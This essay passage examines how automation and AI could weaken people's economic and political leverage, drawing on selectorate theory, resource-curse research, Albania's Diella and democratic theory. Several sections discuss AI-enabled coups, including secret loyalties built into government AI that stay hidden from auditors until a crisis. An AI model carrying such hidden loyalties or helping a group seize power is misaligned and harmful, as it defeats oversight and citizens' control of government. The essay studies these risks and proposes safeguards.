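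The tax would apply only to final use, so a company that bought AI services to run its business would not pay it. This avoids taxing the same product several times, but Alexander's mining and steel companies would pay nothing, because neither sells to consumers. Irwin and colleagues list another difficulty, companies that run their own models, as unsolved. They intend the tax for an economy in which people are still the main consumers. In such an economy, the tax could pay for pensions and hospitals, but it would give nobody a vote in the companies that paid it.

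Limits on ownership deal more directly with who is in control. Millidge wants to prevent AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, while allowing agents that do limited tasks for people. A legislature could apply this to companies by requiring each to have human owners a court could find, banning pairs of companies that own only each other, and capping how much land or electricity a company could control without human approval.

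These rules would prevent an ownerless economy but not a very unequal one, because a single family could own every company and still comply. They would also be hard for one country to enforce alone. A company could avoid them by registering in a country with looser rules and buying its land through a human agent, who would own it on paper but follow the software's instructions.

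## Political power when governments need fewer people

Wealth taxes, public funds and limits on what automated companies may own all require a government that is willing to impose them. In a democracy, voters can remove a government that refuses. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments also look after people for another reason, which may matter even more and applies to dictators too: they need people to do things for them. Their argument that automation threatens this has four steps:

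1. Rulers depend on people to work, pay taxes, run government offices and fight.
2. People can withhold these things, which gives them leverage over their rulers.
3. Machines that do the work remove the dependence.
4. People then lose their leverage, even if nobody changes the constitution.

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, declared himself chancellor of Germany. The army would not fight the rebels. But the trade unions called a general strike, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused him money. He gave up after four days. If software had run the ministries, the bank and the power stations, Kapp might have been able to govern without these people's cooperation, as long as he had the passwords.

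According to Kulveit and colleagues, relying on soldiers and police restrains a government. It limits how badly the government can treat the population it recruits from, and individual soldiers can refuse orders. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grow.

People may not lose every kind of leverage at once. Software could run a tax office years before robots could police a riot, and a government that relies on human soldiers still has to worry that the soldiers' relatives are in the crowd. The political effect may also depend on which jobs machines take. *Automation and redistribution* uses game theory to model firms and workers competing over income, and finds that the political effect differs with the type of automation.

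### Whom a ruler has to please

Even a dictator needs supporters, and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues built a theory on this fact in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They called the people who have some say in choosing a ruler the selectorate, and those whose support the ruler needs to stay in power the winning coalition. In a democracy the coalition may include millions of voters, while a military ruler may need only a few thousand officers. According to the summary of selectorate theory in *The Veto Variable* (2026), the size of the coalition determines how far a leader provides private rewards rather than public goods.

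Suppose a ruler can build a water system for £500 million that would be worth £1,000 to each of the country's 20 million people. He could also just give his supporters money. If *W* is the number of supporters he needs, *v* the value of the project to each of them and *C* its cost, the project is the cheaper way to please them when

*W* × *v* > *C*

Suppose a ruler needs the support of 600,000 soldiers, officials and party members, and can either give each of them £1,000 or build a water system that is worth as much to them. The cash would cost £600 million, so he builds the water system if that is cheaper, and everyone else gets clean water too. If he replaces most of these people with drones and software, he may need only 2,000 commanders and technicians, and can give them the same benefit in cash for £2 million. He then has no political reason to build the water system, even though it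 is worth £20 billion to the country.

In the theory, a smaller coalition is also more loyal, because supporters who overthrow the ruler are less likely to get a place in the next coalition. If a new ruler picks supporters at random from a selectorate of 10 million, each person has a 6% chance of a place in a coalition of 600,000 and a 0.02% chance in a coalition of 2,000.

Technicians could be an exception. If only 4,000 people know how to maintain the machines and any ruler needs 2,000 of them, a technician who changes sides has an even chance of a job under the next ruler. The technicians could therefore demand high pay, and perhaps a say in policy, until the machines could maintain themselves. But they would have little reason to use that influence to secure other people's water supply.

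### The intelligence curse

Governments might also stop needing people's taxes. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares such governments to rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource rather than taxes on their people's work. Political scientists call it a resource curse when such income leaves most citizens worse off or less free. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on AI income to face similar incentives with higher stakes, because spending on people would no longer bring in much money.

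Drago's earlier version, which has the same title, compares advanced AI to coal or oil rather than to the plough or the steam engine. Developing advanced AI takes immense wealth, and a few companies will probably control it. The comparison understates the danger in one way, because oil can only pay for an army, while AI could also fight in one. But it also overstates the danger, because software is much easier to copy than an oil field.

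If the comparison with oil and the four-step argument are right, there should be historical evidence that rulers shared power when they needed or feared people, and that resource income made rulers less accountable.

### Why rulers extended the vote

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites in nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote to prevent revolution. A promise to spend more on the poor would not have been enough, because the elites could break it once the threat of revolution had passed. The vote gave people a lasting way to enforce such a promise.

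Events in England partly support this account. In 1830 farm labourers rioted across the south and east, often smashing the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the following year, but it gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, not to the labourers. The labourers' influence came from their ability to burn haystacks rather than from their usefulness to farmers, which the machines had already reduced. People can therefore have leverage over a government that hardly needs their work, as long as it can't easily suppress them.

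Other extensions of the vote fit the theory less well. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of Britain's elite wanted a larger electorate because politicians would then have to offer public goods, such as sanitation, instead of favours to a few voters. Swiss men voted in 1971 to let women vote in national elections, though they had little fear of a revolution. Leverage explains part of the history of democracy, but some people with power have shared it for other reasons.

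Being needed by a ruler doesn't always benefit people. Kulveit and colleagues say governments provided public education because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Agustina Paglayan, whose research they cite, found that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts to teach children obedience.

### Oil and accountability

Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in 2011. They followed individual countries over long periods, some back to 1800, and found that growing resource income did not generally make a country less democratic. Many oil states had been undemocratic before they found oil.

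Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil from foreign companies and kept more of the profits. If that is right, who receives the money matters more than the resource. AI income might then do little to make governments independent of their citizens as long as private companies keep most of it, though those companies could gain a great deal of influence over the government.

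Norway's government became answerable to parliament in 1884 and all adults gained the vote in 1913, decades before the country found its first big oil field in 1969. It has remained a democracy, which supports Haber and Menaldo. But Norway still taxes its people heavily and depends on their work. Its example shows that democratic institutions can survive a large resource income, which is easier than surviving when the state doesn't need its citizens' labour.

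The ruling families of the Gulf monarchies were in power before the oil money arrived, and the money has helped them stay there. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates charge no tax on personal income and give their citizens generous services and often government jobs, but citizens can't vote their rulers out. Kuwait's elected parliament had more power than most in the region until the emir suspended it in 2024. These governments have shared a lot of money but not much power, so the intelligence curse could take away people's say in government without making them poor.

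The Gulf also shows that the second step of the argument is incomplete. Foreigners make up almost nine in ten residents of Qatar and the Emirates and do most of the work, yet they have very little political influence. Employers can replace them with other foreigners, and the government can send them home if they organise. Workers have leverage only if they are hard to replace and can act together. Automation could weaken both conditions well before it did all the work.

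### A model of automation and repression

In the argument so far, automation makes a revolt less likely to succeed. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, begin with the opposite effect. In their model, workers with low wages have less to lose from a revolt, and owners with high profits have more for them to seize. In the simplest version, the probability that the regime survives is

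(1/β) × (labour's share of income / capital's share of income)

where β measures how rewarding a successful revolt would be. If β is 2 and workers receive 60% of income, the regime survives with a probability of 75%. If automation cuts their share to 40%, that falls to 33%.

Individual companies ignore this risk when they automate because each has only a tiny effect on it, but a government that represents all owners of capital takes it into account. If limiting automation is its only option, it chooses the level of automation that gives workers the highest total wages. Acemoglu and colleagues mention the Roman emperor Vespasian, who rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it because he wanted the poor to be able to earn their living.

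The government can allow more automation if it also redistributes income or represses workers. Redistribution gets more expensive as automation lowers wages, while repression costs a fixed share of output. Repression therefore becomes more attractive as the economy gains capital.

In one of the model's graphed examples, repression consumes 65% of output and leaves a 5% chance of a successful revolt. As automation nears completion, redistribution would cost owners only half their income, but the model's formulas put the chance of a successful revolt at about 38%. Owners would therefore expect to keep 33% of output under repression (0.35 × 0.95) and 31% under redistribution (0.50 × 0.62), so they choose repression even though it wastes almost two-thirds of output.

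Democracy does not solve the problem in this model. Workers vote for the highest tax they can collect, and owners eventually prefer a coup if that rate is above

1 − (1 − χ)(1 − *R*)

where χ is the chance of a successful revolt under repression and *R* the share of output that repression costs. With χ at 5% and *R* at 30%, owners tolerate a tax rate of up to 33.5%. If surveillance software cut *R* to 10%, they would tolerate only 14.5%, less than rich democracies collect today.

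These results depend heavily on owners acting as one. The model assumes they can always carry out a coup at the stated cost. It leaves out soldiers who might refuse and owners who would rather pay taxes than live in a police state. Real owners have different interests, and some sell mainly to the public. The historical evidence is also mixed. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the Mexican state responded to miners' fears of losing their jobs with repression, while American governments responded to coal strikes in 1902 and 1943 with new ways to compensate miners.

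The two accounts of revolt could both be right at different times. Workers might first become angrier while the government still relied on human police, and later lose the power to act. If so, they would have to bargain early. Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce a token tax while they still have reasons to help citizens. But in a Fox News poll that *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites, no more than 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important issue. The essay, published in May 2026, predicts a serious backlash only if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people blame AI, though it describes this number as a guess.

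### Rule by a few and rule by no one

People could lose political power to a small group, or lose it without anyone in particular gaining it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the first danger, which is more familiar, and describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of government or of an AI company could replace staff with AI systems personally loyal to that leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army and ministries later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade or attack.

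Each of these replaces people whose cooperation Kapp needed and didn't get. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about existing dictators. They depend on supporters who could abandon or overthrow them, and an automated army would remove that risk.

The wish to lead makes it more likely that one person will rule without anyone else being able to hold them to account. That person's choices might still decide what happens. Yann LeCun expects AI systems to have no urge to dominate. That is reassuring about the machines, but it would also make them ideal soldiers for someone who does have that urge.

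A country could end up with no person in control of its government, even without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state in which people still vote and politicians still pass laws, but the politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens can't follow the reasons for decisions, and oversight boards need more AI to check those decisions. Crime may be low and public services excellent. But there is no dictator to overthrow, and replacing the politicians changes little.

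Leaders who want to lead could prevent this second outcome by insisting on making the decisions themselves, but a coup might bring it about. In the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant points out that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI to do it, and can't easily use other people to control the machines. Even if the coup succeeds, the new ruler has the same problem as an owner who has stopped studying her company's projects, except that the ruler has a whole country to keep track of.

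### How one loss could lead to another

People who lose influence over the economy might hope to recover it through the state, and to hold the state accountable through public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think these checks could fail together, because harmful influence spreads between the economy, politics and culture as easily as good influence. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people would have the same reason to spend money on politics, and they would have more money than the tobacco companies did.

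Protecting people's incomes can weaken their political power. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their spending power but come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. This is a serious problem for proposals to share the wealth, but it is a reason to protect voting rights along with incomes rather than to leave people without money.

Culture matters because people vote based on what they believe. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority support but can't be sure which policy they will want next. In the model, a single elite does best if the public stays almost evenly divided, because a small push can then produce a majority either way. When AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite divides the public faster.

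Nobody has measured how strong these links are, and they can also work in people's favour. Voters who still control their government can have it regulate companies and protect independent media. So the argument is most convincing where people have already lost much of their influence in one area, and least convincing where voters act before that happens.

### Why the public might keep its power

Retired people do little paid work and don't fight in armies, yet many democracies spend a large share of their budgets on them. They vote, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. This is good evidence that people can have political power without being useful to the government. The comparison has limits, because retired people have children who work and most workers expect to retire. But it shows that institutions can protect people long after they lose the leverage that might have won them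 that protection.

Institutions survive partly because people expect each other to obey them. A general who ignores an election result can't be sure his officers will follow him. If machines replace the officers, that uncertainty disappears unless the machines might also refuse.

Voters could also slow automation. In Jacobs and Zamparelli's model (*Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, 2025), one vote per person leads to less automation than a competitive market when wealth is more concentrated than labour. One vote per dollar may lead to too much automation. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* likewise suggests that voters shut out of an AI boom may prevent it. But the essay also says that Americans won the New Deal, the social programmes of the 1930s, through conflict that included sit-down strikes. Workers whose jobs no longer exist can vote and protest, but they cannot strike.

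Citizens can use AI too. The handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes proposals for communities to use AI to set goals, judge results and govern shared resources. A tenants' group could have software read a city budget that no volunteer has time for. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests at the speed of the institutions they deal with. These tools would make citizens better informed, but a government could still ignore their arguments. It may also have far more computing power, and could order a supplier to shut down the tenants' software.

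Rivalry can also help. In *Polarization by Design*, competition between elites can reverse the drift towards a divided public. A country with several AI companies, strong courts and an opposition party is also harder to seize than one without them. But rivals have less reason to protect everyone else. Medieval barons restrained their kings for centuries without giving peasants a vote. Competition between countries may also push each government to automate its army faster.

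### Safeguards on government AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to put obstacles to a coup in place while many people still have a say. AI systems could refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, much as soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. All copies of a system would probably refuse together, so a ruler could not look for a more willing copy the way he might look for a more willing army unit.

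But whoever controls the training could remove the refusal, and a ruler could change the law first. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) distinguishes takeovers that keep to legal forms from overt ones. If a would-be autocrat tries both, the chance that democracy fails is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*F*₀

where *p* is the chance that the legal route succeeds and *F*₀ the chance that the overt route does. Suppose these are 20% and 10%, which gives a total of 28%. If AI systems refused almost all openly illegal orders and cut *F*₀ to 1%, the total would still be about 21%. A system could go further and refuse orders that were legal but undemocratic, but then it would be judging the government, and it might wrongly refuse an elected one.

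Dividing control addresses part of this problem. A government could require the legislature or a court to approve changes to military AI, and buy systems from several companies so that no single supplier could disable or take over all of them. This works only while the people and companies that share control are independent of each other. One party may have appointed all the officials, and several suppliers may have built on the same model, so that a hidden loyalty in that model would carry over into all their systems. Commanders will also object that getting approval takes too long in a war.

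Outside auditors could search AI systems for hidden loyalties and check what officials have asked the systems to do. They would need access to military secrets and the training process, which governments and companies will be reluctant to give. Even with access, they might miss a loyalty that a skilled developer had designed to appear only during a crisis. An audit also provides little evidence about a system that its developer updates the following week.

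*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that emergency AI systems shut down automatically after a fixed time, that independent boards be able to withdraw permission for a system, and that governments report publicly on how they use AI. Automatic expiry is useful because officials have to argue for keeping a system, but it is less useful if legislators always agree. The US Congress, for example, set an end date for many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made most of them permanent in 2006.

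A country could also keep enough people in its army and ministries that no leader could govern without them. This would preserve the leverage that defeated Kapp, but the state would be slower and more expensive. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more people gain by getting around it, and countries without such limits may pull ahead. The posts would also have to involve real work, because if soldiers only watched the machines, an order could be carried out even if they refused it.

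## Whether people may hand government to machines

People could lose power in a coup, but voters could also give it away if enough of them came to think that a machine would govern better than any politician. So far governments have given AI systems titles and office work rather than power, with the highest title going to a chatbot in Albania.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his government as a minister. He said it would oversee public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, and make them "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services, where it helped people find the right form.

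Diella has no legal power as a minister. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), it was not on the president's list of 16 cabinet members, and the constitution requires every member to be a natural person. Two presidential decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". He therefore kept the power himself, unlike the chief executive who signs whatever the software proposes.

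On 18 September Rama showed parliament a video of Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, reading a speech. Opposition members shouted, banged on their desks and walked out, which ended the debate on the government's programme within minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had got the opposition to argue about an avatar instead of the programme. Channels TV reported that the opposition leader Sali Berisha, a former prime minister who has himself faced corruption accusations, asked, "Who will control Diella?"

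Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees, arguing that the president had invented a new ministry. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It held that the decrees gave instructions to one person, Rama, and contained no general rule for it to review. It also relied on its finding that Diella is a platform that has no legal personality, cannot act independently and does not belong to the cabinet, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

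For future cases, the judges added that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official to whom the law gives a power stays responsible for whatever the AI does with it. A company that loses a tender would therefore still have an official to blame. But the court did not examine the opposition's complaints on their merits, and two judges thought it should have. They argued that a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister is more than a matter of image, as 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports. They have a point, because citizens who believe that a machine awards the contracts may not think of blaming Rama.

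So far, Diella has worked as a help desk. It has handled more than 3 million interactions since January 2025 and helped issue over 160,000 documents, according to government figures reported in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The newest version lets people ask for a document in ordinary language instead of filling in a form. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear after a year.

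AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, is under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders. The authorities have put its director under house arrest and seized more than €40 million. No court had convicted anyone by September 2026, and the suspect tenders did not include the work on Diella, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026), which summarises an investigation by a network of journalists.

Rama has defended Diella by calling Albania a country of cousins, where fair dealing is difficult, and saying that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals. He is right about the software, but people with friends and relatives still decide what it should reward. An official who wants to favour one company can write the requirements so that only that company meets them, and an unbiased machine will then choose it.

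The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, has sued the government for €1 million. She had agreed to play an assistant on a website and says nobody asked her about playing a minister. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's case proceed. Albanians who use the website could make a similar complaint if Diella ever awarded contracts, because accepting its help with forms doesn't mean they agreed to let it govern.

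### AI candidates and AI-drafted laws

A few people have run for office promising to let a chatbot shape or make their decisions. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and offered to follow policies that voters had worked out with a chatbot. He got 179 votes. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, the same year and said a chatbot called VIC would make the decisions. OpenAI cut off his access to its software because he had broken its rules on campaigning, and he lost heavily. In Denmark, an artists' collective founded the Synthetic Party, led by a chatbot, but it did not get onto the ballot in 2022.

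If Endacott or Miller had won, he would have held the office himself, with no legal duty to follow the chatbot's recommendations. Voters would have had to trust his promise to follow them until the next election, as they do with other politicians' promises. OpenAI's decision shows that a mayor who did leave everything to a rented model would govern only as long as the supplier allowed it.

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a new office that will use AI to help write laws. The system is meant to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, track how laws work in practice and propose changes. The government hopes it will speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. It also announced that an AI system would advise the cabinet from January 2026 but have no vote.

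Officials and rulers would still approve each law, but some real authority could pass to the software, which would settle details they had too little time to consider. Emirati citizens would lose little control over legislation because they have little now. The same system would be more dangerous in a country where at least some members of parliament now read the bills.

### What people tell pollsters

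In a survey published in 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would support cutting the number of seats in their national parliament held by people and giving those seats to an AI system with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were against. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60% of Americans did not.

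The national samples were small, averaging about 250 people, so each has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. A narrow majority in one country could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between Spain and Britain is far too large for that. The question was also about only some of the seats, so people who wanted fewer politicians could say yes without wanting a machine to rule them.

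Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested the difference directly in a 2020 experiment with 572 Germans. Participants read that the European Union's budget would be set by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by politicians with the system's help. They considered the AI system alone the least legitimate on every measure. They rated the combination about as highly as politicians alone for the fairness of the process and the quality of the results, but thought it gave citizens less say. This is compatible with Spaniards' enthusiasm, since a parliament with a few AI members also combines politicians and AI.

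The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveys about a thousand people across dozens of countries in each round of its Global Dialogues. In 2025, participants expressed more trust in AI chatbots than in their elected representatives. But trust in representatives is low in many countries, and the two roles differ because a chatbot answers its user's questions, while a representative makes decisions that bind people who voted for someone else.

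Some people wanted to be rid of politicians long before chatbots existed. In a 1998 survey that John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse used in *Stealth Democracy* (2002), about three in ten Americans thought government would run better if unelected experts made the decisions. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that many people don't want to take part in politics and mainly want to be sure that whoever decides isn't enriching himself at their expense. An AI system that seemed to have no interests of its own could appeal strongly to them.

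So LeCun's expectation that people would not "go for this" is doubtful, at least for citizens who never wanted to lead. But a favourable survey answer does not establish lasting consent, because respondents give up nothing by answering and have not lived under the system they are approving. A patient can ask what an operation involves, refuse it or change their mind beforehand. Consent to a government must also be renewable, because people learn what they agreed to only after it has begun. Agreement by 51% would still leave 49% who had not consented.

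### Does it matter who decides if the decisions are good?

If self-government is valuable only because it produces good decisions, and a machine would govern better, people should give up self-government, just as a hospital should replace a scanner when a more accurate one comes along.

Jason Brennan defends the premise of this argument in *Against Democracy* (2016), though his subject is rule by better-informed people. He compares democracy to a hammer, a tool to keep only if nothing works better. Political decisions are backed by force, and Brennan argues that people have a right not to have incompetent decisions forced on them. A defendant could justly complain if a jury convicted him without listening to the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint about an electorate that knows almost nothing about the policies it chooses. He adds that one vote in a large country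 almost never changes the result, so a citizen who lost the right to vote would lose hardly any power.

One of his proposals already relies partly on a machine. Everyone would vote and take a test of basic political knowledge. A statistical model would then estimate what the public would have chosen if everyone had done well on the test, and that estimate would become the decision.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined a despot who managed everything perfectly and asked what kind of people would grow up under him. Mill thought they would become passive, because nobody takes much trouble over public questions that someone else will decide. This is a serious objection to a human despot and probably to a machine as well. But it still judges a government by its results, so a machine that somehow kept its citizens active and curious would escape it.

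David Estlund's objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008) does not depend on results in this way. The argument for rule by experts is that some political decisions are better than others, some people know better than others which these are, and those people should therefore rule. Estlund accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but that gives her no right to control his diet. Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. An AI system's record might settle that disagreement for some questions, such as next year's tax receipts, but it would not for others, such as abortion.

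Joseph Raz gave a better argument for obeying experts in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that someone has authority over people if they would do what they have reason to do more reliably by following that person's orders than by judging for themselves. A good enough machine could easily meet this condition. But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and people who value self-government could argue that the basic direction of their society is one of these.

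Niko Kolodny, in two 2014 articles titled "Rule Over None", locates the value of democracy in social equality. He argues that people object to being inferior to someone else. Brennan points out that a citizen with one vote among millions has almost no power, but no other citizen has more. This is a good reply to Brennan, but a surprisingly weak argument against government by machines. If an AI system governed everybody alike and no person stood behind it, no citizen would be another's superior. Kolodny's argument would then count mainly against whoever trained the system, wrote its goals or could switch it off. Any system likely to exist soon will have people with that kind of control, such as AKSHI's director.

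Philip Pettit's theory of freedom requires more of a machine ruler than good decisions. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could start at any time. He calls living under someone's uncontrolled power "domination". A state avoids dominating its people only if they share control over it and can contest what it does.

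Domination needs an agent with a will, so a flood can ruin people without dominating them. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have a will, so it is unclear whether these systems can dominate people. Pettit counts organisations such as companies and states as agents. If they qualify, a system that pursues goals and adjusts its plans when people resist probably should too.

John Danaher applied these arguments to software in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). He used "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in public decisions. He distinguished secrecy, where people do not know what data others collect about them, from opacity, where they could not follow the reasoning even if they saw all of it. Publishing the code helps with secrecy but does little for opacity. Danaher doubted that people would resist such useful systems, or that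 audits or human reviewers could keep up with them. Today's language models, which came later, can explain their proposals in plain English, though the explanation may not match how the model reached them.

### A city with a flawless ruler

A thought experiment can separate these considerations. A city votes 60% to 40% to let an AI system govern it. The system sets taxes, runs the schools and the police, and makes no mistakes.

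A system that makes "no mistakes" would need more than accurate predictions. It might predict exactly how many people a new tram line will carry, but the line would go through a park that some residents care about more than the tram. If the system follows the majority, someone has already decided that many mild preferences outweigh a few strong ones. If it follows its own view of what is good for the city, Estlund's question applies again. But suppose that its view is correct.

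In the mildest version, residents vote every four years on whether to keep the system, and a simple majority can end it. The city still governs itself, like a cooperative whose members can dismiss their manager.

A vote to remove the system has to be able to succeed, however. If the system counts the ballots, runs the schools and chooses the news that residents see, a result in its favour means little. After 30 years, residents might also keep it only because nobody else could run the waterworks. A city that wanted to keep its choice open would need an independent election office and a reserve of people who took over the work from time to time. Government would be slightly worse while they were in charge, but the city would still be able to give up the system.

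If people handed government to machines and could not vote again on the matter, the decision would be permanent. Mill considered a similar agreement in *On Liberty* (1859) and argued that a man may not sell himself into slavery. The reason for respecting a person's choices is his freedom, and by selling himself he gives up all his later choices. Freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free".

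The comparison with slavery is unfair to the city in one way, because its residents keep their homes, friends and opinions and can move away. But the city's vote is worse in another way, because Mill's man sells only himself, while the majority also gave up self-government for the 40% who voted no. Constitutions sometimes put decisions beyond any majority's reach. Germany's forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. But that rule protects the next generation's self-government, which the city's vote takes away.

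The next generation would soon outnumber the people who agreed. Suppose 60% vote yes, and each year 2% of the remaining original voters die or leave and newcomers replace them. Yes voters would make up 49% of the electorate after ten years and 30% after 35. The same thing happens to every constitution, and nobody now alive voted for America's. For this reason, Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that constitutions should expire after 19 years. A workable right of repeal is less disruptive. If young residents can end the system and choose not to, they have consented to it at least a little instead of simply inheriting it.

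In the last version, the vote is reversible but nobody understands the decisions. The system closes a primary school because of thousands of small effects on traffic, friendships and house prices. Parents can still vote the system out, but it is hard for them to judge the closure because they never see what would have happened if the school had stayed open. Airline passengers can judge an airline without understanding aerodynamics because they know whether they arrived. After a few such school closures, residents would be voting on little more than whether life felt pleasant.

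Voters may already be in a similar position with monetary policy. Few can follow it, so they rely on economists outside the central bank who can, and who argue about it in public. The city's residents could do the same if some people they trusted could test the system's reasons and occasionally win a case against it. If nobody could do that, residents would keep the right to dismiss the system but have no good way to decide when to do so.

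### What people can delegate and still govern themselves

Democracies already let unelected people make important decisions. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates without asking ministers, but the government chooses the inflation target and Parliament can take the power back. Letting software set the rates on the same terms would not be a great constitutional change. Whether people still govern themselves after handing over a power depends more on how they could take it back than on how large it is.

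| What people hand over | How they can take it back | Is it compatible with self-government? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work under fixed rules, such as issuing documents | Officials correct mistakes and courts hear appeals | Yes |
| Advice and drafting, as in the Emirates' plan | Legislators reject or rewrite the draft | Yes, where citizens elect the legislators and the legislators have time to read it |
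| One field with a goal set by law, such as interest rates | Parliament changes the goal or ends the arrangement | Yes, if outsiders can judge the results |
| The whole government, until the next vote | A majority ends it and people take over | Disputed |
| The whole government, permanently | They can't | No |

Philosophers who think self-government matters in itself disagree about the fourth case. On Pettit's view, a vote every four years would not be enough, and people would also need to challenge particular decisions between votes. On Kolodny's view, the main issue is who is behind the machine. Estlund would ask whether a reasonable resident could refuse to accept orders from any machine, even one his neighbours had properly elected. Some reasonable residents surely would refuse, but some also refuse to accept the winner of an ordinary election, and it is not obvious why their objection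 should count for more against a machine.

The disagreement with Brennan's side is sharpest over the right of repeal. Suppose a flood kills 50 people in the city. The system did everything right, and 500 would have died under any human government, but the grieving, angry residents are about to vote it out. Someone who cares only about results, and is certain that the system is as good as it seems, should wish that the decision to adopt it had been permanent. Someone who thinks self-government matters in itself can agree that the residents are making a terrible mistake and still hold that they have the right to make it.
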